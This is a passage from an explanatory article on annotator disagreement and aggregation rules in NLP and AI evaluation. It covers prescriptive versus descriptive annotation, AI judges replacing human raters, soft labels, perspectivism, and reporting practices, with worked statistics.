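| Text qualities such as toxicity, rated by AI judges | Forced choice; response sets | Standard methods picked judges that did up to 31% worse | On SNLI, kappa and prevalence bias favoured the same judge | No, the researchers simulated people's response sets |
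| Words that justify a label | Majority, union and soft highlights | On HateXplain, union training raised one model's IoU F1 but cut its AUPRC | On HateBRXplain, all three metrics favoured majority training over union | No, the training data changed too |
| Preferences between chatbots | Expert and crowd votes; five rules for split votes | Unanimous experts and unanimous crowdworkers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time | Under four of the five rules, both pools gave the same ranking | For split votes, yes; comparing pools also changed the people |
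| Replies used to train reward models | All votes pooled; majority label for each pair | In a three-reply example, the top reply changed from B to A | On MultiPref, predicting a spread of rewards left accuracy about the same | Only in the example |

The toxicity and safety figures are the best evidence that the rule itself changes results, because they come from rescoring mostly the same answers. The highlighted-word result is the weakest evidence, since copied baseline scores or differences in code could explain much of it.

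### When disagreement is a mistake

Whether an evaluator should remove disagreement depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own view, and prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In descriptive annotation, it may be a real difference of opinion, though annotators still make mistakes.

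To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
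| Prescriptive | The same question as the control group, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators. In the descriptive group, annotators would agree about 67% of the time by chance, so the observed agreement of 73.9% is only about 7 percentage points above chance.

The control group's question sounded objective, but its members agreed no more than people who gave their personal feelings. An evaluator can therefore treat disagreement as error only if the guidelines are detailed enough to determine the item's answer, and mentioning criteria in the instructions isn't enough. Even with detailed guidelines, high agreement shows only that people can apply them consistently, not that the guidelines are good.

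The wording of the question can also change the answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people were less likely to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibited. Participants judged, for example, whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Under the same policy, annotators who label features may therefore produce a stricter reference than annotators who label violations.

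### Matching the rule to the claim

| Claim | What to compare the model with |
|---|---|
| "The model follows our written policy" | Adjudicated or reliability-weighted labels |
| "It agrees with people as well as people do" | Individual annotators, with people scored the same way |
| "Few people would find its outputs unsafe" | Rates per rater and per group, from panels of a fixed size |
| "This judge can replace our raters" | The decision that the raters' answers would lead to |
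| "People would accept this explanation" | The nearest annotator's highlights, or soft highlights |
| "People prefer this model" | Votes from a named population, with a stated tie rule |
| "It reflects the range of opinion" | Soft labels |

**Following a policy** is the only claim in the table that calls for prescriptive annotation. If the policy covers an item, that item has a right answer, and people who don't know the policy can outvote those who do. In DICES, a ruling from someone who knew Google's policy revealed the problem with the Fourth of July chat, which more votes from ordinary raters wouldn't have done.

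Reliability weighting also makes more sense here than for opinions, because the Dawid–Skene assumption that each item has one true label is reasonable unless a clause is ambiguous.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they relied on for each label. Most annotation projects don't do this, so nobody can later tell how the guidelines led to the labels. When annotators disagree, the record would help an adjudicator see what needs fixing. If they read the same clause differently, the clause needs clearer wording. If they relied on different clauses, the guidelines need to specify which one takes priority.

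A model can follow a policy perfectly and still make decisions that most users dislike. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines at least let people see the policy and challenge it.

To claim that a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, evaluators need to put the model and the people through the same comparison, as the test by Calderon and colleagues does. Omar and colleagues report that 11 of their 20 datasets don't meet the requirements of such tests, but that their own test works on all 20.

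Panel size matters here too, because replacing one rater out of three changes agreement more than replacing one out of ten. Omar and colleagues therefore allow a smaller loss of agreement in larger panels:

$$\varepsilon=c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1-R_h),$$

where $R_h$ is the agreement among people, $k$ is the panel size and $k_c$ is the panel size for which the researchers chose the constant $c$. If $c$ is 0.1, $k_c$ is 3 and people's agreement is 0.4, the model can lower agreement by 0.06 in a panel of three but only by 0.018 in a panel of ten. Without this correction, evaluators could make the test easier to pass just by enlarging the panel.

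The weak point is that the result depends on the pool, and a model can pass on average while fitting a small group badly.

**Claims that few people find outputs unsafe.** A rate per rater is suitable for comparing studies but is much less informative about any single reply. If no one on a panel of five objects to a reply, the share of the population who would object could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 raters and no objections, the upper limit is about 5%.

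Evaluators with a fixed budget therefore have to choose between many raters per reply and many replies. Röttger and colleagues say that capturing a representative distribution of views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and cite a study that had 641 annotators but only 15 examples. Covering more replies is usually better for estimating an overall rate, but a claim about the worst replies needs many raters per reply.

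Separate rates for each group show objections that the overall rate would hide, but they can be very imprecise. If 10% of a group would object to a reply, an estimate from ten of its members has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points.

**Replacing raters with a judge.** Guerdan and colleagues measure how often the judge and the human population lead to the same decision at a given cut-off, which they describe as a policy choice. This measure is closer to what a platform needs than a general agreement score. However, if people would allow 95% of replies, a judge that allows everything matches their decisions 95% of the time but blocks none of the replies they would block. Evaluators should therefore report wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked replies separately.

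The human decision is also uncertain when the panel is small. Suppose 40% of people would call a reply toxic, and the platform filters replies that at least half of raters call toxic. A random panel of five will filter this reply 32% of the time. A judge that always makes the whole population's decision, which is not to filter it, will match the panel 68% of the time. A second random panel of five would match the first only 57% of the time. Evaluators need to know how often two panels agree to interpret the judge's score, and they need to test the judge again if the platform changes the cut-off.

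**Accepting an explanation.** The nearest annotator is a better reference for claiming that somebody would have given a similar explanation, because a combined set of highlights may not match anybody's reasoning. Soft highlights are better for checking whether the model picked the words that most people thought important.

Neither directly measures acceptance, because people may well accept highlights they wouldn't have produced. Showing people the explanation and asking whether they accept it would be more direct, though their ratings would still need an aggregation rule.

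An evaluator who claims that people prefer a model has to say which people, because they could be Arena visitors, paid crowdworkers or experts. Jha calculates that two models less than about 4.3 percentage points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the annotator pool changes. Only one of the five gaps between neighbours on Jha's leaderboard is larger than that.

The pool and the tie rule can also affect findings other than the ranking. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* used MultiPref to estimate a multiplier for votes between related models, where 1 would mean that their relationship made no difference. For two versions of Tulu 2 that differ in size, the multiplier was 1.47 with ties dropped and 1.32 with ties counted as half a win. It was 1.81 using only crowdworkers' votes and 1.14 using only experts' votes. These may not be real differences, because there was only one such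 pair and the uncertainty range for the 1.47 estimate was 0.83 to 2.37. But a researcher who published only the crowdworkers' figure would report a much larger effect than one who published only the experts'.

Even with a stated population and tie rule, a preference is not a safety judgement.

**Reflecting the range of opinion.** Soft labels suit this claim because they keep the share of annotators who chose each label, which a majority vote discards. Small panels are the main problem. Bachmann and colleagues mention that annotators can report probabilities directly, which gives more information per person. But averaging those reports can hide the difference between uncertainty and disagreement. Five people who are each 60% sure that a comment is toxic produce the same average as three who are certain it is and two who are certain it isn't.

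The choice of distance measure matters too. Xu and Jurgens cite research finding that cross-entropy, and to a lesser extent other divergences, can penalise errors unfairly and hide real differences between models.

It is less clear that training on soft labels makes a model better at choosing a single label. On hate/offensive splits, Muhumuza and colleagues found no significant improvement over majority labels ($p=0.284$). *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reported an improvement on enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Recall on the implicit ones, where annotators disagreed most, rose from 0.608 to 0.706. But the training objective changed along with the labels, so the soft labels may not explain all of the gain.

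### Objections to keeping every perspective

Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism but describe several problems with it, including how to remove careless answers without removing unusual opinions. The traditional method excludes people who often disagree with others, which is what a perspectivist wants to avoid. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether people give the same answer when they see an item again, and also mention control items on which no reasonable person would disagree.

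These checks are better, but they don't catch everything. Someone who clicks "safe" on every item is perfectly consistent and passes any control item whose answer is "safe", so control items need to cover each possible answer. To write them, the researcher also has to decide in advance which opinions are unreasonable, which means judging what disagreement is acceptable.

Another objection to perspectivist methods is that they need more annotations and more computing. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that repeatedly asking minority groups for their views can be an undue burden, especially if the resulting system doesn't serve them any better. Detailed records about annotators can also threaten their privacy.

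Xu and Jurgens cite work by Valette (2024) and others suggesting that detailed labelling schemes may inflate disagreement when poor working conditions make annotators less consistent. If so, an evaluator could pay for more detailed labels and mistake disagreement caused by fatigue for differences in perspective. Paying annotators properly and limiting how much they label in one session may improve the data more than a better aggregation rule would.

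The most practical objection is that somebody eventually has to decide. Gordon and colleagues point out that a model could reproduce the distribution of opinions perfectly and still lead to decisions that many users reject. Fleisig and colleagues note that most perspectivist papers still evaluate their models against majority labels, partly because researchers lack other ways to judge a single output.

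This is a good reason not to treat soft labels as a complete solution, but they are still worth collecting. A majority label fixes the cut-off at 50% before anyone has considered how harmful different errors would be. With soft labels, a platform can use the same ratings to set a 10% cut-off for threats and a 50% cut-off for rudeness. The people responsible still have to choose the cut-offs, but they can see what they are choosing.

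Jury learning, a later system from Gordon and colleagues, predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the developer specify the makeup of the "jury" whose votes count. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that content moderators chose juries more diverse than the full set of annotators, and that this changed 14% of toxicity decisions. That doesn't show the new decisions were better. The jurors' votes are also predictions, and Xu and Jurgens warn that models with little data on a group may reproduce stereotypes of its members.

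Sometimes a developer can avoid the conflict by changing the output. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of one person who wants a reply without discrimination and another who wants a short one. They may disagree about two existing replies, but both could be happy with a third. Personalised replies can also help, though not if a user wants the system to confirm misinformation. Neither approach helps much with a decision to remove a post, because that affects everyone who might have read it.

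### What evaluators should publish

Evaluators should ideally publish every individual answer with a code for the person who gave it. This is the most useful thing they can publish, because other researchers can then apply a different rule without collecting new data. Evaluators also need to plan for several people to judge the same items. Jha says that two of the four preference datasets examined couldn't support a comparison of pools because they had discarded annotators' identities. That is true of HelpSteer2's public release, but in PRISM, the other dataset, only one person rated each conversation, so keeping identities wouldn't have helped. Where privacy is a concern, evaluators can leave out demographic details or give them only to approved researchers.

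Fleisig and colleagues also recommend publishing how researchers selected annotators, how many items each person labelled, and which people or data they excluded and why. The number of items per person matters because a few very active annotators can supply most of a dataset. The instructions should be public too, along with what annotators knew about the purpose of the labels.

Evaluators should choose the main aggregation rule before they see the results. Five rules and three metrics give 15 possible scores, and it is easy to find a reason to prefer the most flattering one. The plan should specify the rule, the cut-off, how ties are handled, the panel size and the grounds for excluding annotators.

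Jha's written plan was to report an unchanged ranking if Kendall's τ and the lower end of its confidence interval were both above 0.9. In both datasets τ was 1.00, but the lower ends were 0.867 and 0.733. Without the plan, readers could not have known that the evidence for a stable ranking fell short of the standard set in advance.

The same paper also shows why every figure needs a stated rule. Jha reports that expert and crowd labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons between closely matched models, 50.3% for the middle group and 51.4% for models far apart in quality. Jha does not specify how split pools were handled, so readers can only guess which rule produced these figures. Their average is close to the 49.8% produced by the rule "A > Tie > B", and not to the 44.9% from the rule Jha used for the leaderboard.

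Evaluations should report results under other aggregation rules next to the main result. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, scored classifiers against majority labels and then against two kinds of soft label. It excluded the same two annotators each time, so differences in the scores couldn't come from whose labels were counted.

One of its soft labels shows why the number of annotators should appear beside the score. If $k_i$ of $N_i$ annotators call a post anti-immigrant, the soft label is

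$$q_i=\frac{k_i+1}{N_i+2}.$$

This keeps a few votes from producing complete certainty. When all the annotators say yes, the soft label is 0.80 with three annotators and 0.875 with six. If the annotators were unanimous on every post, a classifier that always matched them would have an expected accuracy of only 80% with three annotators per post and 87.5% with six, a difference due entirely to the size of the panel.
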